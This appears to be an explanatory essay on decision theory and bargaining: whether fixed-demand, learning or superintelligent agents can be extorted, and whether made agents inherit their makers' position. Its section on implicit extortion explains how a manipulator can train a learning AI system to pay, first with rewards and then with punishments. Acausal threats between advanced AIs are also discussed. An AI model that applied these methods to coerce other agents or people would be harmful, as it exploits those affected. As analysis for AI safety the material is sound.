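# Can very simple agents be bargained with, and do created agents inherit their makers' bargaining position?

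## What does it mean to bargain with an agent, or to extort it?

In bargaining, two or more parties settle how to divide something that none of them can have without the others' agreement. Economists and philosophers study it with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Most of that work assumes the parties can think about each other, and some of the harder puzzles involve parties who cannot. For example, a machine that demands nine tenths of every sum cannot be extorted, because no threat changes what it does. For the same reason, it seems able to take most of the money from anyone who would rather have one tenth than nothing. A common reply is that such a machine is either just a thing, with no stake in the outcome, or somebody's product, in which case the real party to the bargain is its maker. This debate is part of decision theory, the study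 of how a rational agent should choose, where an "agent" is anything that selects actions, such as a person, a firm or a program.

### Two games over ten dollars

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to split $10. The other, the responder, either accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. In the demand game, each player names a share of $10 without seeing the other's number. Each gets the share they named if the two add up to $10 or less, and otherwise both get nothing. Demands of $5 and $5 pay out, and so do $9 and $1, but $6 and $5 do not. A house sale with one buyer and one seller has much the same structure. Any price between the least the seller would take and the most the buyer would pay leaves both better off than no sale, and they haggle over the price within that range.

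A best response is the action that pays an agent most, given what the other side does. A responder who cares only about the money in this one round does best to accept even $1, and a proposer who knows this offers $1 and keeps $9. In the demand game, the best response to $9 is $1, and the best response to $5 is $5. Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly $10 is stable, because neither player gains by changing only their own demand, so the rules do not single out the even split. A player's best demand depends on what they expect the other player to demand. If the other player will demand $5 with probability p and $9 otherwise, demanding $5 earns 5p dollars on average and demanding $1 earns a sure $1, so demanding $5 is better whenever p is above one fifth.

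Because so much depends on expectations, a player would like to fix the other's in advance. A commitment is a visible and irreversible limit on one's own later choices. A player who commits to demanding $9, and shows this before the other has chosen, turns the demand game into an ultimatum. Kokotajlo (2019) illustrates commitment in *The Commitment Races problem* with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because only the other driver can still swerve to avoid a crash. Kokotajlo worries about agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their present options came about. Such agents give in to credible threats unless they give enough weight to reputation, and each has reason to commit before the other does.

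The hard part of extortion is making the threat credible. In an example from Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob own $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. If Bob believes her, he loses far less by paying. But once he has refused, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and gains her nothing, so if she cares only about her own money she will not press it, and if Bob knows this he can ignore her. For the threat to work, she has to commit in advance to pressing the button if he refuses. She then gains $1,000 if Bob pays and loses $500 if he does not, so she gains on average only if the chance that he pays is above one in three. Baumann then gives Bob a button of his own, which would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If Bob is certain to press his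 button in response to hers, a refused threat costs Alice $2,500, and the chance of payment she needs rises to five in seven.

### Threats, warnings and offers

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) uses the word "threat" more narrowly than most people do. When someone announces that they will do X unless you do Y, Parfit calls the announcement a warning if X would be worse for you but not for them, and a threat if X would be worse for both of you. Alice's button is a threat. A reader's comment under Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* gives an example of a warning, in which a lender will repossess the house if the mortgage goes unpaid. The lender does better with the house than with neither house nor payments, and would take it even if the prospect of repossession had never led any borrower to pay. A borrower who resolves to ignore warnings as well as threats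 will lose their home.

To extort someone is to gain a concession by making a threat that you would not have made if they had been certain to refuse. Parfit gives the example of two people on a desert island who cannot deceive each other and who never knowingly act against their own interests. One of them becomes a "threat-fulfiller", someone who always carries out threats whatever the consequences, and acquires a bomb that could blow up the island. The other now has to work as a slave, but can escape by becoming a "threat-ignorer" just as visibly. The bomber then has no reason to make the threat, because he knows that it would fail and that he would then carry it out and die.

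It is harder to tell a threat from a hard but legitimate offer. Baumann observes that the payoffs have the same structure in both cases. Alice and Bob are in effect haggling over what Bob will pay Alice to leave the button alone, and any price he would pay leaves both better off than the explosion. The two cases differ in how their outcomes compare with a default, which Baumann tentatively defines as what each party would have done if simply maximising their own utility. Trade leaves both parties better off than the default, while extortion threatens to leave the target worse off. A seller who walks away from a low bid leaves the buyer no worse off than before, whereas Alice would leave Bob with nothing.

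The default is not always easy to identify, though. In the forum discussion of *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, one contributor imagines a bystander who will pull a drowning child from a pond only for $1,000. This feels like blackmail because people expect a rescue, even though the bystander only proposes to do nothing unless paid. When firefighters strike, city hall and the union each accuse the other of endangering the public.

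In the ultimatum game, a responder who announces that they will reject anything under $5 is making a threat in Parfit's sense, since rejection leaves both players worse off. So is a person who refuses to co-operate without the largest share, which is one of Parfit's examples. Most people would call the first a defence of a fair share and the second extortion. The payoffs don't distinguish the two cases, so the distinction has to rest on some idea of a fair split. Two honest bargainers may disagree about what is fair, which is why some writers recommend accepting unfair offers only some of the time.

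### Choosing a policy

A policy is a rule, fixed in advance, for what an agent does in each situation it may meet. Taking an umbrella this morning is an act, while taking one whenever it rains is a policy. Usually it doesn't matter whether an agent chooses acts or a policy, because the best policy consists of the best act in each situation. But when somebody else is acting on a prediction of what the agent would do, the best policy may include an act that would not be the best choice on its own.

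*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives an example called counterfactual blackmail. An artificial agent has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher known for honesty obtains the agent's source code, can predict the agent perfectly from it, and writes a virus that would crash the market, costing the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each. The virus lies dormant for a day after its release, and only a $100 million payment from the agent within that day will stop it. The researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus only when quite sure that the agent will pay.

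Under causal decision theory, the standard academic account, an agent compares acts by their effects, holding fixed whatever the acts cannot change. The virus is already out when the demand arrives, so the agent pays $100 million rather than lose $150 million or more by refusing. The researcher released the virus because they foresaw that the agent would pay. An agent with a policy of refusing would lose nothing, because the researcher would read that policy in its code and not release the virus. Soares and Fallenstein add that a designer who follows causal decision theory, and who decides beforehand what sort of agent to put in this position, will build one that refuses.

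Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes logical decision theory as a family of theories, none clearly ahead of the rest, that share the principle that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure. That output appears everywhere the procedure runs, including inside an accurate prediction of the agent. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which sets out one member of the family, compares the agent and its predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other. An agent that reasons this way refuses even after it has received the demand, because if its procedure yields "refuse", the researcher would have predicted this and sent no demand.

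Policy choice alone would be enough to resist counterfactual blackmail, but it fails in a variant that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail. Here the researcher already holds a copy of the agent's original code, and the agent can rewrite itself before the researcher decides. A causal agent sees no point in rewriting itself, because nothing it does now can affect the copy, so it remains willing to pay. A logical agent expects the copy to reach the same conclusion it does, so it rewrites itself to refuse. Soares and Fallenstein concede that nobody had a fully satisfactory formal account of this reasoning, which asks what would follow if a fixed procedure had given a different output.

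Refusing can be the better policy even when the prediction is imperfect. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a smaller case in which a blackmailer demands $1,000 not to release information that would cost each side $1,000,000. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, while paying always costs $1,000. Above one error in a thousand, paying is better, and their agent pays. (The error rate they print for that case, 0.011%, looks like a slip for 0.11%.) In counterfactual blackmail, refusing remains better at much higher error rates because the demand is so large compared with the harm. If the damage is exactly $150 million, refusing beats paying until the researcher misjudges refusers two times in three.

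Many philosophers still reject this conclusion. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and who will never face a similar situation again. Schwarz argues that this person should obviously pay, because even if people who refuse are seldom blackmailed, this person already is being blackmailed. Parfit had reached a similar verdict by continuing the island story. The bomber, forgetting that the former slave now ignores threats, makes the usual threat to get a coconut. The former slave refuses, and the bomber blows them both up. Parfit thought it was rational to acquire the disposition to ignore threats but irrational to act on it.

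Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. He also points out that an ordinary causal agent proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to submission would rarely be blackmailed either. The dispute is therefore about whether the act of refusing is rational. Schwarz, Parfit and the logical decision theorists all accept that a known disposition to refuse discourages blackmailers who check for it before making a threat, and the argument about simple agents relies only on this shared claim.

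A policy of refusing to pay protects an agent only if the threatener examines that policy before acting. In counterfactual blackmail, the researcher studies the agent's code and leaves agents that would refuse alone. If the researcher instead released the virus whatever the code contained, an agent that refused would lose $150 million, while one that paid would lose $100 million. Baumann finds no obvious winner even when two agents can read each other's code. The target might refuse and the threatener give up, or the threatener might commit to carrying out the threat and the target, seeing this, might pay.

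### Three kinds of simple agent

Forum writers use "rock", "stone" or "boulder" to mean an opponent that never looks, but they apply these words to things that behave quite differently under pressure. One short exchange in the comments under Samin's post involves three different opponents. A reader asks whether someone who refuses all threats should also refuse to swerve for a boulder rolling towards the car, or for a charging animal too dim to model the driver's thoughts. Samin replies that "stone" meant a player with very deterministic behaviour in a game with known payoffs.

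The boulder has no preferences, so a driver who swerves to avoid it rewards nobody. Swerving is a concession only in the loose sense of adapting to a physical hazard, like carrying an umbrella when it rains.

Samin's stone does have something to gain. It is a fixed-demand agent, which makes the same demand whatever the other side does. If it names $9 in the demand game and the other player refuses by naming $5, the stone misses out on money it wanted, but it still names $9 in the next round.

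A responsive agent changes its behaviour with the incentives others set, whether or not it understands them. A dog that gets scraps by whining at the table will whine more, and will in time whine less if the family stops feeding it there, without any notion of what the family is thinking. A driver who sees an animal charge once cannot tell whether it has learned from earlier charges that people get out of the way, which would make it responsive, or is bolting in panic, which would make it closer to the boulder.

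### Two claims about simple agents

The claims in this report concern acausal bargaining, in which the parties cannot communicate and act only on their predictions of each other. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (Knight Lee, 2025) describes two artificial superintelligences (ASIs) on opposite sides of the universe. Each simulates the other, one to show that the offer is honest and the other to show that it has accepted.

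Lee was responding to thought experiments about agents so simple that anyone who thinks about them can see that they can't be negotiated with and must be given whatever they want. In April 2025, Lee wrote that in real life such agents "have no power in acausal trades". Some are stupid, like actual rocks. The rest were made by more intelligent beings, and the trade is then with those beings. Lee is making a claim about power, that very simple agents have none in such trades, and a claim about builders, that anyone who deals with a made agent is really dealing with its maker. If the claim about builders holds, a made agent has its maker's bargaining position, meaning what the maker could expect from the negotiation given its alternatives, its information and what it can commit to.

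Lee gave each claim a sentence or two in a post making a larger argument, and within days added a note that the larger argument might have a fatal flaw. The claims are worth assessing separately, and "stupid" is too broad a term for doing so. A boulder has no bargaining power because it wants nothing from a trade. It is much less clear that a fixed-demand agent has none, since an agent known for always demanding $9 gets $9 from every opponent who plays a best response.

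## Can an agent that does not understand threats be extorted?

Others can take very little from a fixed-demand agent by threatening it, however much it can take from them. Consider again Alice's button from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, with the same $1,000 demand. Suppose she always presses it when Bob ignores a threat, which costs her $500 and him $10,000, and that Bob has one of the three policies below.

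| Bob's policy | Alice makes no threat | Alice makes a threat | What the threat earns Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only under threat | Alice $0, Bob $0 | Alice +$1,000, Bob −$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| Never pay | Alice $0, Bob $0 | Alice −$500, Bob −$10,000 | −$500 |
| Always pay | Alice +$1,000, Bob −$1,000 | Alice +$1,000, Bob −$1,000 | $0 |

Alice gains only by threatening the Bob who pays only when threatened. The Bob who always pays would have given her the money anyway. If a threat raises the chance of payment from p to q, it earns Alice 1,000(q − p) − 500(1 − q) dollars on average. When the target doesn't respond to threats, q equals p, so the threat brings in no extra money and still costs her $500 if he doesn't pay. This is true whether Bob is a boulder, a one-line program or a person who refuses on principle to give in to threats.

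### Targets that cannot hear or understand

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that intelligence and strength are often handicaps in bargaining. A threat of mutual destruction does not deter an adversary who is too unintelligent to understand it or too weak to control the people he represents. Someone who seems unable to understand a threat, or hopelessly stubborn, may therefore never be threatened. Schelling thought genuine ignorance might work best because it is more convincing than pretense.

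A decade later, in *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling compared British and American diplomats' attempts to warn Mossadegh, the Iranian prime minister of the early 1950s, to telling a new puppy that you will beat it to death if it wets the floor. He wrote that the threat can't work if the puppy can't hear you, understand you or control itself, and that in that case you probably won't bother to make it. Understanding is therefore not enough, because a puppy that understood the threat but couldn't control its bladder would be just as poor a target.

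People sometimes make themselves hard to threaten on purpose. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) relays a report that patients in mental hospitals cultivate an inability to hear or understand, which makes the staff's disciplinary threats less effective. He advises soldiers facing a riot to avoid eye contact and act as if they cannot tell rioters apart, so that the crowd can see that no message is getting through. The secret ballot protects even voters who understand a threat, because they cannot prove how they voted. Someone threatening them could not tell whether they obeyed, and so has no reason to make the threat.

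The opposite happens to Isabella in *Measure for Measure*. Angelo holds her brother prisoner and plans to execute him, but has no reason to torture him. When Isabella comes to plead for her brother's life, Angelo threatens to torture him unless she sleeps with him. In Schelling's analysis, the torture is useful to Angelo only as a threat, and it becomes useful when someone arrives who can hear the threat and cares about it. By the same logic, Schelling suggested, half seriously, a law that would lock up a kidnap victim's friends and relatives at once, so that the kidnapper would have nobody to ask for a ransom.

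These defences work only if the threatener knows about them. If he wrongly thinks that his message has arrived, he may commit himself to the threat and then have to carry it out, and both sides lose. If Alice thinks there is an even chance that Bob will pay, when in fact he never does, she will threaten him, because she needs only a one in three chance, and he will lose everything he has. The target also has to be deaf to the threat before the threatener commits himself. As Schelling points out, being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good if the sender can no longer withdraw the threat.

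Forum writers on commitment races make a related distinction between exploiting an agent and harming it. Exploiting an agent means benefiting at its expense. Nobody benefits from threatening a rock, so nobody can exploit one, but a threatener can still smash it. The threatener might do so by mistake, as Alice does, or because it has a policy of punishing every refusal, adopted in the hope of meeting targets that give in. One participant said that an agent that never concedes to bullies escapes exploitation almost by definition. Ensuring that refusal also leaves the agent better off is much harder, because that depends on how many of the bullies it meets will check, before acting, whether it would give in.

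### A learner that yields without knowing why

A patient opponent can extort an agent that does not understand threats, as long as the agent responds to how it is treated. Owners house-train puppies in the same way. Press and Dyson (2012) proved a version of this for the iterated prisoner's dilemma in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does. In the iterated game, the same two players play repeatedly, and each can base their next move on the earlier rounds.

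Call the extorter X and her partner Y. She needs to remember only the previous round, and her whole strategy consists of four probabilities. If both players cooperated last time, she cooperates again with probability 11/13. If she cooperated and he defected, the probability is 1/2. If she defected and he cooperated, it is 7/26, and if both defected, she never cooperates. She looks like a somewhat grudging reciprocator, but these numbers tie the two players' long-run average scores together by the equation

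s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P).

Here s_X and s_Y are the players' average scores, P is the 1 point that each gets when both defect, and χ (chi) is what Press and Dyson call the extortion factor, which is 3 in this case. However Y plays, X's average score exceeds 1 point by three times as much as Y's does.

The scores are easy to check by hand when Y always cooperates. In each round, either both cooperate or only X defects. X switches from cooperating to defecting with probability 2/13, and back with probability 7/26. In the long run she must make the two switches equally often, so she cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. Y gets 3 points in those rounds and nothing in the rest, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. X gets 3 points in those rounds and 5 in the rest, an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. Her gain above 1 point is 2.73 and his is 0.91. The same method gives the scores when Y cooperates at random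 half the time, or never.

| How often Y cooperates | Y's average score | X's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

Y scores higher the more he cooperates, and every increase in his score raises hers by three times as much. If both had always cooperated, each would have averaged 3.

To prove that the equation holds however Y plays, Press and Dyson treat the game as a Markov chain, in which the chances of the next state depend only on the present one. They show that any weighted sum of the two long-run scores, plus a constant, equals a fraction whose numerator is the determinant of a four-by-four matrix. One column of the matrix depends only on X's four probabilities, and another contains the corresponding weighted sum of payoffs, plus the constant. X can choose her probabilities to make these two columns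 proportional, which makes the determinant zero. The weighted sum of scores plus the constant is then also zero, which is the equation X wanted. Such strategies are therefore called "zero-determinant". Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, is the fair member of the family, with χ equal to 1. A longer memory does not help Y, because for any long-memory strategy he uses, some short-memory strategy gives X the same score.

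X can't be indefinitely greedy. With χ at 5, she can get at most 3.94 and Y at most 1.59. As χ grows without limit, her best score approaches 13/3, about 4.33, while his falls towards 1, and he no longer has any reason to cooperate.

The outcome depends on what sort of player Y is. Press and Dyson call him "evolutionary" if he adjusts his play to raise his own score without considering X's score or her strategy. They simulated such a player against an extorter with χ set to 5. He took small steps in whatever direction improved his score, and he ended up giving X the maximum in all ten runs they show and in a much larger number of others. They did not prove that this always happens, but in these simulations the extortion worked on a learner with no concept of a threat or even of an opponent.

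Y has another option if he has a theory of mind, by which Press and Dyson mean that he sees X as someone who could change her strategy in response to his. He can defect, which lowers both their scores, hoping that she will settle for a smaller χ. This makes the game an ultimatum game in which X's choice of χ is the proposed split. But if X has set her strategy running and "gone to lunch", as they put it, nothing he does will change her strategy, and he does best to give in like the simple learner.

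"Extortion" is a strong word for what X does. Y gets more than the 1 point he would get if neither cooperated, so judged against that default, X is driving a hard bargain but not making Y worse off. The proof shows that a partner without understanding can be made to accept terrible terms, which is a slightly weaker result than showing that an extorter can take what the partner already had.

Extortion also limits its own spread. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a collection of comments on the paper, the game theorists Sigmund and Nowak object that the learner in the proof adapts but does not evolve, since evolution happens to populations. In a population where extortion pays, extorters become more common and meet each other more often. Two players who each insist on twice the other's gain both gain nothing. In the same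 collection, Press compares the extorter to biologists running directed evolution experiments. They keep adjusting the environment so that the microbes that most serve their goal do best, which doesn't require the microbes to know what the goal is.

### How people respond to an extortionate program

People do have a theory of mind, so they should resist extortion more. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested this on 60 people from first-year biology courses in Kiel and Hamburg. Each played 60 rounds for money against a computer program, without knowing how long the game would last or what kind of opponent they had. Thirty faced one of two extortionate programs. The other thirty faced one of two "generous" programs, which also tie the two players' scores together but let the human score higher. Against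 all four programs, a player would earn the most money, on average, by cooperating in every round.

The extortionate programs earned more than their human partners, as the theory predicts, but less than the generous programs did. The strongly extortionate program averaged 19.2 euro cents a round, and the strongly generous one 23.7. People cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortionate programs and in 67.7% against the generous ones, and the gap did not close with practice. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one person in thirty facing a generous program. Against the strongly extortionate program, someone who cooperated ten percentage points less often earned 1.1 cents less a round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents.

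Hilbe and colleagues thought it unlikely that their subjects had simply run out of time to learn that cooperation paid, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives, yet people still learned to cooperate with them. They attributed the refusals to a concern for fairness, which more than half the participants mentioned in a questionnaire afterwards. The refusals also make sense as bargaining by people who may have thought that someone on the other side would notice. But the programs could not change their strategies, so resisting could not get better terms.

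A later experiment suggests that people don't always resist extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that the extortionate strategy earned more than the generous one when the game was long enough and the human players knew they faced a computer. Once they had learned the game, they cooperated about as often with extorters as with generous programs, and more than half of the extorters ended with a higher average score than mutual cooperation would have given them. This is roughly what Press and Dyson's argument predicts, since punishing a program with a fixed strategy can't make it change. The result would also fit if people care about fairness only towards other people. Because these players had both more time and more information than Hilbe's, comparing the two experiments can't show which of the two made the difference.

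D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort each other in repeated games. These attempts succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. In the other games, they only caused cooperation to break down.

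### Extortion that no one announces

A manipulator can also extort a learning system without announcing a threat, leaving it worse off than if the two had never met. Whenever the target fails to pay, the manipulator does something harmful. The target eventually learns that not paying leads to harm, and starts to pay. AI safety researchers call this implicit extortion.

The main worry concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that have brought it reward. Such a program might get a request for $100 every day and suffer a costly cyberattack whenever it doesn't pay. A person would recognise the extortion at once, but the program may learn only that paying works out best. Subtler versions could fool people too. If a rival runs a smear campaign every time a company changes its product, the company may conclude that its customers dislike change.

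This can be profitable even when the damage is expensive to inflict. Suppose it costs the manipulator $500 to cause the target $150 of damage, and the manipulator demands $100 ten times. The target is a learning program that has settled on paying but still refuses one time in ten to test whether refusing works better, which is a high rate for an important decision. The manipulator collects $900 and spends $500 punishing the one refusal, for a profit of $400. Refusing costs the program $150 and paying costs it $100, so it learns to keep paying.

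In general, implicit extortion is profitable when the product of two ratios is greater than ε (epsilon), the fraction of the time that the learner experiments with not paying. The first ratio is the manipulator's gain from a payment divided by the target's loss from it. The second is the target's loss from a punishment divided by the manipulator's loss from carrying it out. In the example, the ratios are 1 and 0.3, so their product is 0.3, which is greater than the ε of 0.1.

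This rule is easy to derive if the manipulator inflicts just enough harm to make refusing worse than paying. If a payment brings in b and a punishment costs k, the manipulator profits when (1 − ε)b > εk. The ratio b/k must therefore exceed ε/(1 − ε), which is close to ε when the learner seldom experiments. Alice faced the same calculation when she decided whether to threaten Bob, but she had to worry about how likely he was to refuse. A well-trained learner refuses only when it experiments.

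Training the learner costs the manipulator most at the start, when the learner hardly ever pays and the manipulator would have to punish it constantly. The manipulator can avoid this by starting with rewards. It might return $20 for every $10 the learner sends, then, once the habit has formed, lower the reward until it barely covers the payment. After that, it can phase in the punishments. At every stage, paying is the better choice for the learner.

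A more sophisticated learner is not much safer. One that builds a model of its surroundings and plans with it will learn that it gets attacked if it doesn't pay, and will plan to pay. It is also unlikely to learn from experience that a tendency to pay attracts extortion, because that effect appears over a longer period than the one in which it adjusts its behaviour. The logical decision theories described earlier would recommend refusing as a policy, but an agent can apply their reasoning only if it recognises that someone is extorting it. If it treats the attacks like bad weather, it will pay to avoid them without recognising that, unlike the weather, they happen only because the attacker expects them to change what the target does.

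People are partly protected from extortion by vindictiveness, which makes them fight back even when it doesn't benefit them, and by a general suspicion of patterns that seem too convenient for someone else. Biological evolution has no such instincts, but it is usually safe because a manipulator would have to keep up the pressure for many generations of the target. Bacteria breed fast enough to make this possible. When some of them develop resistance to one antibiotic, doctors make an extra effort to wipe them out with another, which in effect punishes the species for becoming resistant. The analogy is loose because doctors would treat the infection anyway, so it applies only to the extra effort they make in order to affect how bacteria evolve.

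This argument uses illustrative numbers and doesn't measure any real system. It still shows that understanding is the wrong test for whether an agent can be extorted. The boulder and the fixed-demand agent are safe because they don't respond to incentives. The simple learner understands nothing but does respond to incentives, and it may be the easiest to extort.

### Why people do not trade with ants

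If threats can work on a creature that merely responds, offers might work on it too. This matters to the debate over whether advanced AI systems would trade with people, where a common objection is that people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, takes the objection to mean that humans are so much bigger and cleverer than ants that they can take anything the ants have. She thinks this is broadly wrong, because ants could do useful things for people, even if only by leaving the house when asked. In return, a householder might gladly put a plate of honey in the garden, and the ants would avoid being poisoned. On her account, the deal never happens because nobody can tell the ants about it.

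Besides being unable to talk with us, ants may lack the concepts that a deal requires, or the memory and stable identity to keep a promise they made five minutes ago. Grace suspects that simple trades would need little of this. She also points out that people and AI systems could talk to each other, so they would not face the main obstacle to trade between people and ants.

A weak reasoner who is told the terms of an offer clearly doesn't need a model of the person making it. Schelling gives the example of someone holding a bear by the tail, who would like to let go but can do so safely only if the bear can bind itself not to attack. He imagines a bear that can choose sensibly between options put in front of it but can't work out for itself what another player would choose. This bear could still make a deal if its partner spelled out the terms and it had some way of showing that it would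 keep to them.

One reply to Grace replaces the ants with bees. Beekeepers house their colonies and take some of the honey, and bees matter a good deal to human plans even though no one has explained the arrangement to them. Whether this counts as trade depends on how much agency trade requires. If mutual benefit is enough, bees trade with people, and arguably gut bacteria do too, but neither does if both sides have to agree to the terms. The arrangement with bees works because their behaviour already suits the beekeeper. It would be much harder to get ants to do something new in exchange for honey that they find later and somewhere else.

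A different reply is that being able to talk isn't enough. According to the principle of comparative advantage, even a country that is worse at producing everything can gain from trade by concentrating on what it is least bad at. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that in Ricardo's example, in which England and Portugal exchange cloth and wine, each country owns itself. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still want to divide the work efficiently, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend entirely on what he wanted. Their alternative to trading would be death, rather than supporting themselves as in Ricardo's example.

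That change in the alternative also separates an offer from a threat. The abilities that would let ants accept honey for leaving the house would also let them give in to a householder who threatened to poison them unless they did some unpleasant job. A creature that can respond to terms can be given offers or threats, and which it gets depends largely on its power to walk away. Ants can't respond to terms, so householders poison them without making either.

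### Threats from minds that nobody can model

In acausal bargaining the parties cannot tell each other their terms, so each has to work out what the other would want. Some people have worried that a distant mind, such as an alien civilisation or a future AI system, might extort them in this way. The mind would predict that they could imagine its demands, and would resolve to punish simulated copies of them if they did not comply. Most writers on the idea think this cannot work on humans, because humans cannot model such a mind well enough.

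One reason is that the mind would gain nothing by carrying out its threat. It would like people to believe in the punishment, but it would rather not spend resources on punishing anyone. A person who is only imagining the mind cannot tell whether it would follow through, so its real policy does not affect whether they comply. The case is like that of the voter behind the curtain, except that here the target cannot see what the threatener does. Someone who gives in anyway resembles the Bob who always pays, since the mind gets its concession without needing a threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that commitment is hard to prove even between parties who can talk, if the threatener can carry out the threat only in the distant future.

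Another reason is the difficulty of the modelling. To make a specific, conditional deal with a superintelligence, a person would need to predict in detail how it reasons, including how it reasons about them. That would take vastly more computing power than a human brain has, and vaguely picturing a powerful being is not enough. Nor would the person know what the being wanted. For any imaginable mind that demands chocolate ice cream, there is another that demands vanilla, and a threat cannot get someone to comply if they have no idea what it demands. One worried forum writer replied that this was no comfort, since it might mean punishment whatever one did. But a mind gains nothing by punishing people who could not have known its wishes, so it has no reason of this kind to do it.

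The model may not have to be so detailed. The same forum writer suggested that the threat could come from an ordinary alien with a superintelligence at its command, and that perhaps people could predict such an alien well enough. Others replied that nobody knows anything about what aliens want, and that one would still have to model the alien modelling oneself. Another view is that acausal trade would seldom rely on simulations, because they take so much computing power. Agents might instead reason in general terms about what other agents would agree to, much as people predict strangers every day without simulating their brains. If that is right, a rough model might be enough for a trade, and the objection from computing power would be much weaker.

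The formula for Alice's threat shows roughly how accurate a person's rough model of the distant mind would have to be. Let p now be the chance that the person complies if the mind would not really follow through, and q the chance that they comply if it would. For a person with no insight into the mind, p and q are equal. With Alice's payoffs and p at 10%, following through is worthwhile only if q is above 40%, so the person would have to be quite good at telling real threats from empty ones. A faint suspicion that was right slightly more often than not would be no use to the mind. But this threshold depends on the cost of carrying out the threat. If pressing the button cost $5 instead of $500, q would need to be only about half a percentage point above p. The argument that people are safe is therefore weakest for a mind so rich that punishment costs it almost nothing, although even that mind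 would need the person's guesses to depend somewhat on its real policy.

Advanced AI systems might be able to model each other in far more detail than people can model any of them. At least one writer thinks acausal extortion between humans and AI systems probably doesn't work, but is quite worried about what will happen once such systems exist, because this argument would no longer apply.

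## Why can a fixed demand beat a cleverer opponent?

The stubbornness that makes a fixed-demand agent a poor target for threats can also make it a strong bargainer. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a version of the demand game that they credit to Vladimir Slepnev, who described it in 2011. A human and an artificial agent each write down how much of the $10 they want, in whole dollars. The agent can simulate the human completely, while the human can't simulate the agent but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. The human writes 9, and the agent writes 1 because it has foreseen this.

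### Nine dollars against one

Neither player makes a mistake. Once the agent has foreseen the 9, it gets $1 by writing 1 and nothing by writing any other number. The human knows the agent will choose this way, and so can work out that it will answer any number n below 10 with 10 − n. Writing 5 would earn the human $5, and writing 9 earns $9. The human doesn't write 10 because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote, and so would have no reason to write 0.

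Two equally matched players would probably have taken $5 each, so the agent's foresight costs it $4, which goes to the human. Soares and Fallenstein call the result "uncomfortable" because it seems wrong that an agent does worse by predicting better. Forum writers know it as the "stupid winner" paradox.

In the ordinary demand game, a player who wants $9 has to commit to that demand and show the commitment to the other side. Here the human doesn't need to show anything, because the agent can already predict the human's demand. The result is the same as if the human had written 9 in plain view and left the room. Readers of the forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* disagreed about whether this is a commitment. One said that the human simply makes a move. Another replied that the effect is the same, since the agent no longer considers that the human might ask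 for less.

The human can predict the 1 from one general fact, that the agent foresees its opponent's number and then does the best it can. A third reader thought the human must also be a perfect predictor, but knowing this fact is enough. The fact is essential, because a human who wrote 9 would get nothing against an agent that wrote 5 whatever it foresaw.

The human's plan can work even if the agent's predictions are imperfect. Suppose that when the human is going to write 9, the agent recognises this with probability p, and otherwise expects a 5 and writes 5. Writing 9 then earns the human 9p dollars on average, while writing 5 earns a sure $5, so 9 is better if p is above five ninths, or about 56%. An agent that recognises a 9 only half the time gets $5, because the human does better by writing 5. If the agent improves to 60%, the human switches to 9 and the agent's average income falls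 to 60 cents, compared with $1 if it predicted perfectly.

### When the agent can simulate its predictor

The same difficulty arises in a variant of Newcomb's problem. In the original, a predictor offers an agent two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the money is already in place. Logical decision theories recommend taking only the opaque box, because an accurate predictor will have put the $1,000,000 there if the agent's decision procedure leads it to take only that box.

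In Gary Drescher's variant, known as "agent simulates predictor", the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can reason about the agent in general terms. It concludes that the agent will simulate it, learn what it predicted, treat the contents of the opaque box as settled and take both boxes to get the extra $1,000. So the predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent takes both boxes and gets only $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't simulate the predictor might have got $1 million.

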